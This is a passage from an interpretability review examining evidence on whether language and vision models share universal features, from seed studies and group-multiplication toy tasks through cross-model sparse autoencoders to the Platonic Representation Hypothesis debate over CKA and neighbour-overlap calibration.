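*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a separate study despite its similar title, followed five GPT-2 models from the start of training and found that universal neurons appear early and that more than 80 per cent remain universal at later checkpoints. Removing these neurons significantly increased the models' loss, so they matter to the predictions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared two-dimensional maps of the internal structure of four small language models trained from different seeds. The large-scale structure was very similar, including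 a fin-shaped group associated with spacing. But during training, some tokens split off from the main body in only two of the four models, and the researchers didn't know why.

The small number of universal neurons is only weak evidence against universal features. If superposition is common, two models could represent the same feature along directions that involve different neurons, and a search for matching neurons would miss it. But the result doesn't support universal features beyond this small group either, since we would also expect few matches if most features differed between seeds.

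### Tasks with a known solution

Nobody has a list of the features a language model should learn, but on a small mathematical task, researchers can work out the possible solutions in advance and see which ones each network finds. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) did this with groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The network receives two elements, *a* and *b*, and must output their combination, *ab*.

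One of these groups, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so its table has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of task, trains networks on a random 40 per cent of the table and tests them on the remaining 8,640 pairs. The test pairs are new combinations of elements seen in training, so a network can do well only by learning the rule.

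The solution is easiest to see for a clock with 113 hours. Choose a whole number *k* and represent each hour *a* as a rotation by *ka*/113 of a full turn. Rotating by the amounts for *a* and *b* gives the rotation for *a* + *b*. The network can then give each possible answer *c* the score

2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, apart from multiples of 113. For 50 + 80, the highest-scoring answer is 17. Every *k* from 1 to 56 gives the right answer, and a network can add the scores from several of them. The task therefore has many correct solutions that share one method but use different rotations.

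For other groups, larger matrices take the place of rotations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, and irreducible representations are the basic ones from which all others are built. Chughtai and colleagues treated each irreducible representation as a feature. They trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used this general method. In one network trained on S₅, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest of the variance didn't change the loss.

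However, networks with different seeds learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅, which has six irreducible representations apart from the trivial one. Most networks learned two, typically a one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. Some learned others, or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Efficiency doesn't explain which representations the networks learned, because the standard representation was more common than another four-dimensional one that would have performed better with weights of the same total size.

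The researchers described this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Strong universality would mean that all similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the models follow common principles but differ in how they implement them. Someone who had studied one S₅ network could list the representations that another might learn, but couldn't predict which ones it would learn. The seed may have less influence on which features a language model learns, because a network needs only a few representations to solve S₅, whereas text contains many regularities that each improve prediction a little. But the features of text may not form a short fixed list like the representations of S₅.

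In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) later challenged Chughtai and colleagues' account of what these networks compute. They analysed networks with one hidden layer trained on S₅ and on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. It relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups contained in the full one, and on their cosets, which divide the full group's elements into classes of equal size. For example, the 120 elements of S₅ fall into five classes of 24 according to where the first object ends up. A network can find the right answer by combining several such classifications.

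The dispute matters for universality because the two research groups disagree about what the features are, even in very small networks trained on a task whose mathematics is fully understood. A feature might be a matrix representation on one account and membership of a coset on the other. But the evidence for variation between seeds doesn't depend entirely on which group is right. Chughtai and colleagues measured how closely each network's output scores matched the pattern associated with each representation, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Those patterns differed between seeds, whatever mechanism produced them.

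### The same features or only the same space?

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested what happens when a dictionary is moved from one model to another, even though the models' coordinates don't correspond. The study used small two-layer transformers that read sequences of brackets, and nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different seeds. The dictionaries came from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

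McCann measured how well a dictionary trained on one model could reconstruct another model's activations, using explained variance. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. In the Pythia models, direct transfer scored between −2.11 and 0.75 on average, depending on the layer, and scores were negative from the third layer onward. McCann then ran both models on the same batch of text and fitted the single rotation *R* that brought their activations closest together. The formula, known as orthogonal Procrustes, is

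*R* = argmin ‖*A*₂*R* − *A*₁‖

where each row of *A*₁ and *A*₂ is the centred activation of one model for the same token, and *R* must preserve lengths and angles. After this rotation, the old dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The fitted rotations looked random. The distance between *R* and a matrix that changes nothing is √(2*d* − 2 tr *R*), where *d* is the number of dimensions and tr *R* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *R*. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99. McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no difference.

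Direct transfer should fail even between models with the same features, so its failure isn't evidence that their features differ. Apart from complications caused by normalisation, we could rotate a transformer's residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave every output unchanged. Little in training favours one set of coordinates over another, so random starting weights should lead to arbitrarily rotated spaces. The failure doesn't undermine the 2023 result either. McCann says Bricken and colleagues compared the angles between dictionary directions, but their 0.72 was an activation correlation, which wouldn't change if we rotated a model together with its autoencoder.

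One result in the preprint is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, directions in the Pythia dictionaries had close counterparts in other seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). If the spaces differed by a random rotation, we would expect the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions to have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training. The high cosines would then come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

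McCann concludes that dictionaries are universal up to rotation. Reconstruction is poor evidence for this, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations built from different features. Suppose we apply the earlier dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, with its simple encoder, to a second model that has four features. These point up, down, left and right, and exactly one is active at a time, with strength 1. The second model's activations have the same average and the same spread in every direction as those of a model that uses the three dictionary directions in the same way. The dictionary reconstructs "right" perfectly and makes a squared error of 0.25 on each of the other features. It therefore explains 81 per cent of the variance, or 84 per cent after a 15-degree rotation, although the two models have different features.

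McCann's own control suggests the same problem. In the bracket models, the dictionaries scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. They scored only slightly higher, 0.97 to 0.99, on the rotated activations of another seed. A high reconstruction score therefore mostly shows that the two seeds' activations have a similar overall shape.

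Testing whether individual features match requires comparing what each latent responds to. McCann applied one model's dictionary to both models and correlated each latent's activity across them. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 at every layer without the rotation. Depending on the layer, the rotation raised the average to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15 to 51 per cent of latents then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers some agreement between individual features, but much less than one might expect from the reconstruction scores.

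These correlations may underestimate how many features the models share. The rotation minimises the total error, so common and strong features influence it much more than rare ones, which it may align badly. The dictionary also comes from only one of the models, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on each model and looked for the best match. If a single rotation mapped nearly every latent of one model onto a latent of the other that responded to the same texts, the models would share both their features and the angles between them. In McCann's data, this is plausible for some latents. For the rest, the restored reconstruction shows only that the models' activation spaces have a similar shape.

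## Do models of different architecture, size or modality share features?

If features have some existence beyond individual models, they should also recur in models that differ in more than their random seed. Researchers look for such features in two ways. One is matching, in which they train a separate dictionary for each model and then pair latents that are active on the same texts. The other is to train a shared dictionary, which has a single set of latents for several models.

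Matching can miss a shared feature if the two dictionaries split it differently. A shared dictionary avoids this, but its training rewards agreement between the models, so some of the agreement researchers find may come from the training.

### Matching across architectures

Researchers match latents by correlating their activations, as in the two-transformer experiment of 2023, so the models can have different numbers of neurons and layers. But models with different tokenizers split text into different tokens, so the positions at which to compare latents don't automatically line up. Matching studies therefore usually choose models with the same tokenizer.

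In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each token direct access to every earlier token, while Mamba processes the text in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. Both models learned from the same texts. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then compared the latents over a million tokens.

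On average, a Pythia latent had a correlation of 0.74 with its best match in Mamba. The average was 0.76 when the match came from a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.81 when it came from a second set of autoencoders trained on the *same* Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02, whereas retraining the autoencoders alone lowered it from a perfect 1 to 0.81. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.02, because the search covered all layers and Mamba has twice as many, which gave each Pythia latent about 590,000 candidates in Mamba but only about 295,000 in the second Pythia model.

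Matched latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth: a latent from Pythia's third layer usually matched one around Mamba's sixth. Single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models.

More than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs and found mostly very simple latents that respond to a particular letter, prefix or punctuation mark. For more complex latents, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents could respond to the same theme but be most active on different examples of it, which lowers the correlation even if the features are much the same. Latents with very poor matches were mostly uninterpretable. The best matches are therefore the least surprising, since both models receive the same tokens and a latent for a single token requires little computation.

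The researchers also studied the induction circuit, the part of a language model that continues a repeated sequence, rather than only individual latents. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, this circuit raises the score of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. They found similar circuits in both architectures, but Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late. The two models thus seem to compute much the same thing in different ways, as one would expect if their features have the same content but are represented differently.

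### Matching across model sizes

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares models of different sizes and generations from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. It tests whether paired latents are also arranged similarly in the two models' activation spaces. For instance, if the directions for "January" and "February" are close together in one model, a similar arrangement would put them close together in the other.

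1. Pair the latents by activation correlation.
2. Discard pairs whose strongest responses are to punctuation, spaces or other tokens without much meaning, pairs with none of their top five tokens in common, and pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
3. Put the directions of the remaining latents in the same order and compute how similar the two arrangements are.
4. Shuffle the pairs at random, compute the similarity again, and repeat to find out what scores chance would produce.

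They measured similarity in two ways. SVCCA finds combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that rise and fall together across the paired latents, and averages the correlations of the best ones. RSA computes the distance between every two directions in one model and checks whether the corresponding distances in the other model have a similar order. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B (the names give the number of parameters, in billions), the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, although random pairings scored close to zero.

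Some groups of related latents were especially similar across models. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. Latents for countries also scored well in Pythia, but in two Gemma models they scored 0.39, which wasn't significantly above the 0.17 for random pairings.

Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, because a higher score requires only that a latent's partner give some information about where the latent's direction lies. This is much weaker than showing that one set of directions is a rotated copy of the other, which would give an RSA score of 1 because rotation preserves distances. The low RSA scores aren't strong evidence of different arrangements either. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles, so the distances between them are almost equal and small errors can change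 their ranking.

Typically about 20 per cent of the pairs survived the filters, but only 7 per cent did in a comparison of two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each. Some of the discarded latents may still have had counterparts, since the filters would remove a feature for line breaks even if both models shared it. The surviving pairs may also be unreliable matches. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens, and a latent that is active once in 10,000 tokens would appear only about twice in such a sample. Lan and colleagues describe the features they found as "weakly universal" and report that a notable fraction of latents is specific to each autoencoder.

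### Models that share no vocabulary

A more demanding test would compare models that have no tokens in common. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes one using Goldfish, a collection of small language models for 350 languages. The models have the same architecture, but each learned from text in a single language, and they share neither parameters nor vocabulary. Since the tokens of a Finnish sentence don't correspond to those of its Swahili translation, the test would compare latents over whole sentences. Zhou and Salhan would give each model translations of the same sentences, correlate the latents' activity, and pair latents one to one to maximise the average correlation. A group of matched latents would count as universal if it covered at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the languages, depending on the threshold.

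Zhou and Salhan expect to find such groups for punctuation, numerals and other very general patterns, and expect related languages to share more features. But their three-page paper is a plan without results, so it isn't yet evidence either way. One of the baselines also needs revision. Shuffling the order of one model's latents before matching can't change the result, because the matching procedure will find the same pairs again. Their plan to scramble which sentences correspond is a better test of how much agreement chance would produce.

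### Shared dictionaries

A shared dictionary also requires activations that correspond to the same piece of text. This is difficult for models from different companies, because one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by extending a procedure that Jiralerspong and Bricken designed for two models. The procedure starts all the models at the same point in a text and compares their next tokens. If the tokens spell the same thing, it records each model's activation there and moves on. Otherwise it adds the next token to whichever piece of text is shortest, such as "9" to "198", and repeats this until all the pieces match. It then records each model's activation at the last token of its piece, when every model has processed the same text. In 93 per cent of cases, the first tokens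 already matched.

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, are an early form of shared dictionary. A crosscoder combines the activations of several models into one list of latent activities, then reconstructs each model's activation from that list, using separate directions for each model. Researchers mainly use crosscoders to study how fine-tuning has changed a model. They are less suited to testing whether a feature recurs, because each latent has a single activity shared by all the models, so there are no separate activities to correlate between models.

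*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared dictionary of latents on several vision models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latent activities, and the decoders are trained to reconstruct every model's activations from them. The latents range from colours and textures to object parts and faces. Many were active on the same images in models with different architectures and training objectives, and these accounted for much of what the dictionary could reconstruct. But one model, DinoV2, also had features of its own. The shared dictionary recovered a significant fraction of the concepts found by dictionaries trained separately on each model, along with some shared concepts that the separate dictionaries seemed to lack. Those extra concepts could be real features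 that separate training misses, or they could exist only because joint training favours latents that work for every model.

### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models come from four organisations and have four different tokenizers. As in the vision study, each has its own encoder and decoder. For every aligned position, the encoder of model *m* produces a list *a*ₘ of 32,768 numbers, one for each latent. In half of the training steps, the method uses all four lists to decide which latents are active:

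active latents = the 128 largest entries of Σₘ *a*ₘ / ‖*a*ₘ‖

Dividing each list by its length ‖*a*ₘ‖ gives the models equal influence. Without this division, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total because its activations are much larger than those of the other models. In the remaining training steps, the list from one randomly chosen model determines which latents are active for all four.

Each model keeps its own values for the active latents and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder must then rebuild the model's activation from these values and, after adjusting for scale, from each other model's values. The second requirement ties each latent to the same content in every model. If latent 8,319 meant "free" in Llama and "bar" in Qwen, Llama's values would help little in rebuilding Qwen's activations.

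After training, the shared dictionary works on a single model without the others. Tested this way, it explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for dictionaries dedicated to one model each. When the researchers replaced a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted almost as well as it did with a dedicated dictionary.

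The shared latents also activated similarly across models, with a median correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.428 for the best matches between the dedicated dictionaries. This comparison favored the dedicated dictionaries, because each of their latents was matched with the best of thousands of candidates, while a shared latent has only one counterpart in each model.

The 0.428 is far below the average of 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but Pythia and Mamba used the same tokenizer and training data, and Wang and colleagues searched every layer for matches instead of just one. An average as high as 0.74 is probably not typical of models from different companies.

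Ognev and colleagues also matched two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, and found a median correlation of 0.77. Latents in the shared dictionary agreed across different models about as closely as latents in two separate dictionaries of one model. One explanation is that separately trained autoencoders divide up the same features differently, so matching them underestimates how much the models share. But the shared dictionary's training could also have created some of the agreement.

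### How much of the agreement is built in?

The training procedure directly rewards agreement between the models. An encoder lowers the loss by producing values that the other models' decoders can use to reconstruct those models' activations. When the models select latents jointly, the same latents are active for all four by construction, so a high correlation in that case is partly due to the selection rule.

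Tests of SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, show how misleading joint selection can be. Ognev and colleagues found that its latents had a median correlation of 0.94 when the models selected them jointly, higher than the new method's 0.90. When each model's scores determined its active latents separately, SPARC's median fell to zero. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it comes mostly from rarely active latents. The medians were still between 0.74 and 0.77 on a core of about 7,600 latents, but agreement on the rest of the dictionary disappeared.

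The 0.785 for the new dictionary comes from the harder test, in which the active latents are selected separately for each model. For a given piece of text, the four models' lists of 128 active latents had 59 in common on average, compared with about 3 by chance. This answers the part of the objection about the selection rule but not the part about training, since the encoders had already learned to agree before the test.

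Some of the agreement comes from a training requirement that each model's values help to rebuild the others' activations. Removing this requirement in an earlier version of the experiment lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. For a typical latent, the number of texts in all four models' top 50 fell from 20 to 10. Much of the agreement remained, but training affected that too, because the models still selected latents jointly for part of it.

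A stronger test is to add a model that had no influence on the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the four models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth, repeating this with each model in turn. The added models agreed with the others as closely as if the dictionary had been trained on all four, with a median correlation of 0.785. The frozen latents explained about 98 per cent as much of the added models' variance as a dedicated dictionary did. The procedure also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after the dictionary was trained.

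These results make it unlikely that the latents are an artefact of compromise among the original models. But the new encoder learned to reproduce the latents that the original models select, and it can do so even if the new model has different features. Suppose the original models have a feature for weekends, while the new model has one for Saturday and another for Sunday. The encoder can add the two directions together and match the weekend latent perfectly. The latents must also be enough to rebuild the new model's activations, which rules out some of these cases, because a weekend latent alone doesn't specify the day. But the reconstruction can still be good if other latents supply the missing information. The result therefore shows that a simple encoder can read the shared latents from the new model's activations, and that together they preserve most of what a dedicated dictionary would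 capture. The new model may still divide that information into different features.

If the models shared features in a stronger sense, we would also expect matching latents to have similar effects. Ognev and colleagues amplified individual latents in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose the most. For a typical latent, the overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, well above the zero for mismatched latents but far from complete. This probably underestimates the agreement, because it misses translations. A latent for geological strata, for example, promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But some latents, such as one for the names of months, respond to the same texts in every model and still don't produce the matching text when amplified. The researchers conclude that the models' functional agreement is only partial.

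The shared dictionary is less informative about features that models don't share. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents, 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, that responded in just one model. But a latent that helps to rebuild one model's activations lowers the total loss less than one that helps with all four, so training is biased against model-specific latents. Model-specific features may account for some of the variance that the dictionary doesn't explain.

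### A shared space before the dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) align models and search for features in separate steps. They first train an interface that converts each model's activations into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and back. The training rewards placing different models' activations for the same text close together. Because tokenizers split text differently, the researchers use only positions where all the tokenizers end a token.

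They then trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder on points in this space from four models, Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, without labels showing which model each point came from. For each pair of models, they took the 32 latents most active for each model on the same text and measured the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 32 with 24 latents in common, for example, have an overlap of 24/40, or 0.6. Overlaps among the four models ranged from 0.591 to 0.614. A fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, was not used to train the interface or the autoencoder. After the researchers connected it to the frozen interface, its overlaps with the other four were between 0.602 and 0.613, compared with about 0.001 for random sets.

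OLMo shares active latents with the other models as much as they do with one another. However, to connect OLMo, Kim and colleagues trained its adapter to place each activation close to the average position of the other four models for the same text. The autoencoder gives the same output for the same point, so nearby points will usually activate many of the same latents. The overlap is therefore evidence that a simple adapter can align OLMo with the other models, but only weak evidence that a dictionary trained on OLMo alone would contain those latents.

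The shared latents also lose some information that the models use. Replacing activations with the shared dictionary's reconstructions increased next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for dedicated dictionaries.

Before training the interface, the researchers tested whether a linear map could convert each candidate model's activations into those of Llama accurately enough to identify the right text among 4,096. They kept the four models that succeeded at least 98.6 per cent of the time and excluded the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The results therefore apply to models already known to be compatible, and can't establish that language models in general share features. A model that fails the test may still have the same features, since a smaller Gemma-3 model worked well in the shared dictionary of Ognev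 and colleagues, although at a different depth.

### Larger models, different data and other modalities

None of these studies compares the features of frontier models. Lan and colleagues matched latents in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues connected models with up to 14.8 billion parameters to their interface, but reported the overlap of active latents only for their five main models, which have at most 7.3 billion. Larger, more capable models might converge on the same features because they capture the regularities of text more accurately, or they might add many rare features that depend on the details of their training. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, whole representation spaces become more alike as models improve, but that could happen without individual features matching.

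The studies also haven't separated the effect of the models from that of their training data. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same texts, and the models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same public web. Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia, which they hadn't used to train it, and found a median correlation of 0.72. They conclude that the sharing is a property of the models rather than of the shared training text. But their test changed only the text used to study the models, not the text the models had learned from. A better test would compare models trained on deliberately different data, such as Zhou and Salhan's monolingual models.

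There is even less evidence that models of different modalities share features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* compares vision models with one another, and the remaining studies compare language models with one another. These comparisons don't show whether a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text represent dogs by the same feature.

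## Do whole representation spaces become alike as models improve?

Researchers can compare two models without identifying any features by checking whether the models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. For example, if photographs of a beach and a harbour lie close together in a vision model's activation space, researchers can check whether their captions also lie close together in a language model's. This comparison doesn't require a dictionary or a common tokenizer, and it works across modalities.

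In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, training objective and kind of data. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They found that the more capable language models arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the images.

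Huh and colleagues also suggested a mechanism. Some idealised networks, which learn to tell what occurs together with what, represent two things *a* and *b* by vectors whose inner product (a measure of similarity) is

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would if they were independent. It depends on the data, not the network, so two such networks would learn the same inner products from data with the same statistics. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains real models. Images and text may have different co-occurrence statistics, and there is no evidence that the statistics of billions of items fit into a few thousand dimensions. The derivation also assumes particular training objectives, and its relevance to language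 models is unclear.

### Neighbours and distances

Most of the debate concerns two measures. One, neighbour overlap, compares which inputs lie closest together in each model. For each input, we list its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, then average over all inputs. If *k* is 10 and the lists share three neighbours, that input contributes 0.3 to the average.

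Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For each model, we subtract the average activation and put the inner product of every two activations in a table *K*. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖)

where ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale. Rotating one of the spaces changes neither measure.

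Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 is perfect. But CKA is 0.94, because the distances between inputs are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 9 and 10 in the other. CKA can also be higher than neighbour overlap. If one model places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 100 and the other places them at 0, 2, 3 and 100, CKA is above 0.999 because the distant point dominates it. Neighbour overlap is only 0.75, because the second input is closest to the first in one model and to the third in the other.

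### How much similarity is due to chance?

Larger models can have higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is width. With many dimensions and few inputs, even unrelated activations produce somewhat similar tables. For randomly paired inputs, the expected CKA is √(*D*_A *D*_B)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs and *D* is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA is about 0.10 if both effective dimensions are 100, and 0.49 if both are 500. The expected overlap between sets of *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

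The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer went with their own captions, recomputed the highest score over all layers, and repeated this many times. They took as their threshold τ a score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the observed score *s* to

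calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of image–caption data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall shape, based on the best-fitting rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only nearby points showed no alignment after calibration, so the models in a pair seemed to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

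This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had based their case on neighbour overlap and reported only a "very weak trend" for CKA.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the highest score over layers can itself remove the rise in CKA, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers. In a made-up example, a small model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and chance gives 0.20 at every layer. A larger model reaches 0.56 at a layer where chance still gives 0.20, but at another layer, which has a high effective dimension, its real score is 0.45 and chance gives 0.40. With these chance levels as the thresholds, calibrating the maximum gives the small model 0.38 and the larger one (0.56 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.27. At the layer that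 produced the 0.56, however, the larger model's calibrated score is (0.56 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.45, so the correction makes similarity appear to fall when it has risen at that layer.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. Within each family, they computed the rank correlation between CKA and model size, which is 1 if CKA always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

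| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, although the researchers had predicted it would weaken there too. When they instead calibrated CKA at a layer chosen in advance, the middle or the last, the trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that whether whole spaces converge is still an open question.

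That seems right, but their results don't establish convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so scores in random order would rise steadily with size one time in six. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. In the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they limited extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, and then scaled each activation to the same length. When they only scaled the activations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So in this family, even the rise in neighbour overlap depends on limiting a few extreme values.

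The overlap is also small. For pairs of a vision model and a language model, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.091 among ten nearest neighbours with 256 images, so the models typically shared fewer than one neighbour in ten. With 16,384 images, the median fell to 0.0085. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another paper from 2026, had reported a similar collapse and concluded that the models share only a coarse structure. Some of the fall occurs because the test gets harder. In a larger collection, an input's ten nearest neighbours are much more like it, so the models must match on finer distinctions. Chance overlap falls too, and the observed overlap is about twice the chance level with 256 images and 14 times that level with 16,384. The models seem to share some fine structure, but most of it differs between them. By contrast, overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their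 seed hardly changed with the size of the collection.

### Structure without distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole space and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. To compare global structure without distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models' trees share, ignoring their lengths. This overlap rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration, so the paper concludes that models converge globally in which inputs are connected.

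However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, usually matched more often than chance, but there was no clear evidence that they matched more often in larger models. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global convergence beyond what neighbour overlap provides.

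The study's results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues gave each neighbour that two models shared a weight, which was lower the more the models disagreed about its distance:

weight = exp(−|ln(*d*_A/*d*_B)| / τ)

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are the distances in the two models, adjusted for the overall scale of each space, and τ is now a tolerance. With τ = 1, the weighted overlap was 85.6 per cent of the ordinary overlap. It fell to 39.2 per cent with τ = 0.1 and 5.8 per cent with τ = 0.01, and it rose less with capability as the test became stricter. But the strictest tests penalise very small disagreements. With τ = 0.01, a neighbour whose distances differ by 10 per cent counts for almost nothing. The loss at τ = 1 is about what we would expect if the distances typically differed by 17 per cent. Distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway, so this is only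 moderate agreement.

### Are untrained models alike too?

If similarity comes from learning about the world, trained networks should be more alike than untrained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite. They compared 14 language models on 800 problems from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 with trained weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Chance would give an overlap of less than 0.02, so the corrections discussed above can't explain this result.

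Usama and Chang attribute the high baseline to the models' shared architecture and conclude that training makes models less alike. The texts may also contribute. A network with random weights can still turn similar texts into similar activations, so two untrained networks may have similar representations because both preserve similarities already in the texts. The four benchmarks have different formats, and CKA could be high mostly because every model separates the formats.

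The claim that training makes models less alike is less well supported. The paper doesn't identify which layers the 0.612 comes from, and elsewhere it reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained figure. Similarity also varies greatly with depth. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Training may therefore increase similarity in some layers and reduce it in others.

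Usama and Chang also compared problems most models solved with problems most models failed. If models converge because they represent reality correctly, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Instead, CKA was 0.830 on the easy problems and 0.897 on the hard ones. This shows that models can have similar representations when they are wrong, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the difference was clear in science and popular misconceptions, negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics.

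### Similar spaces and shared features

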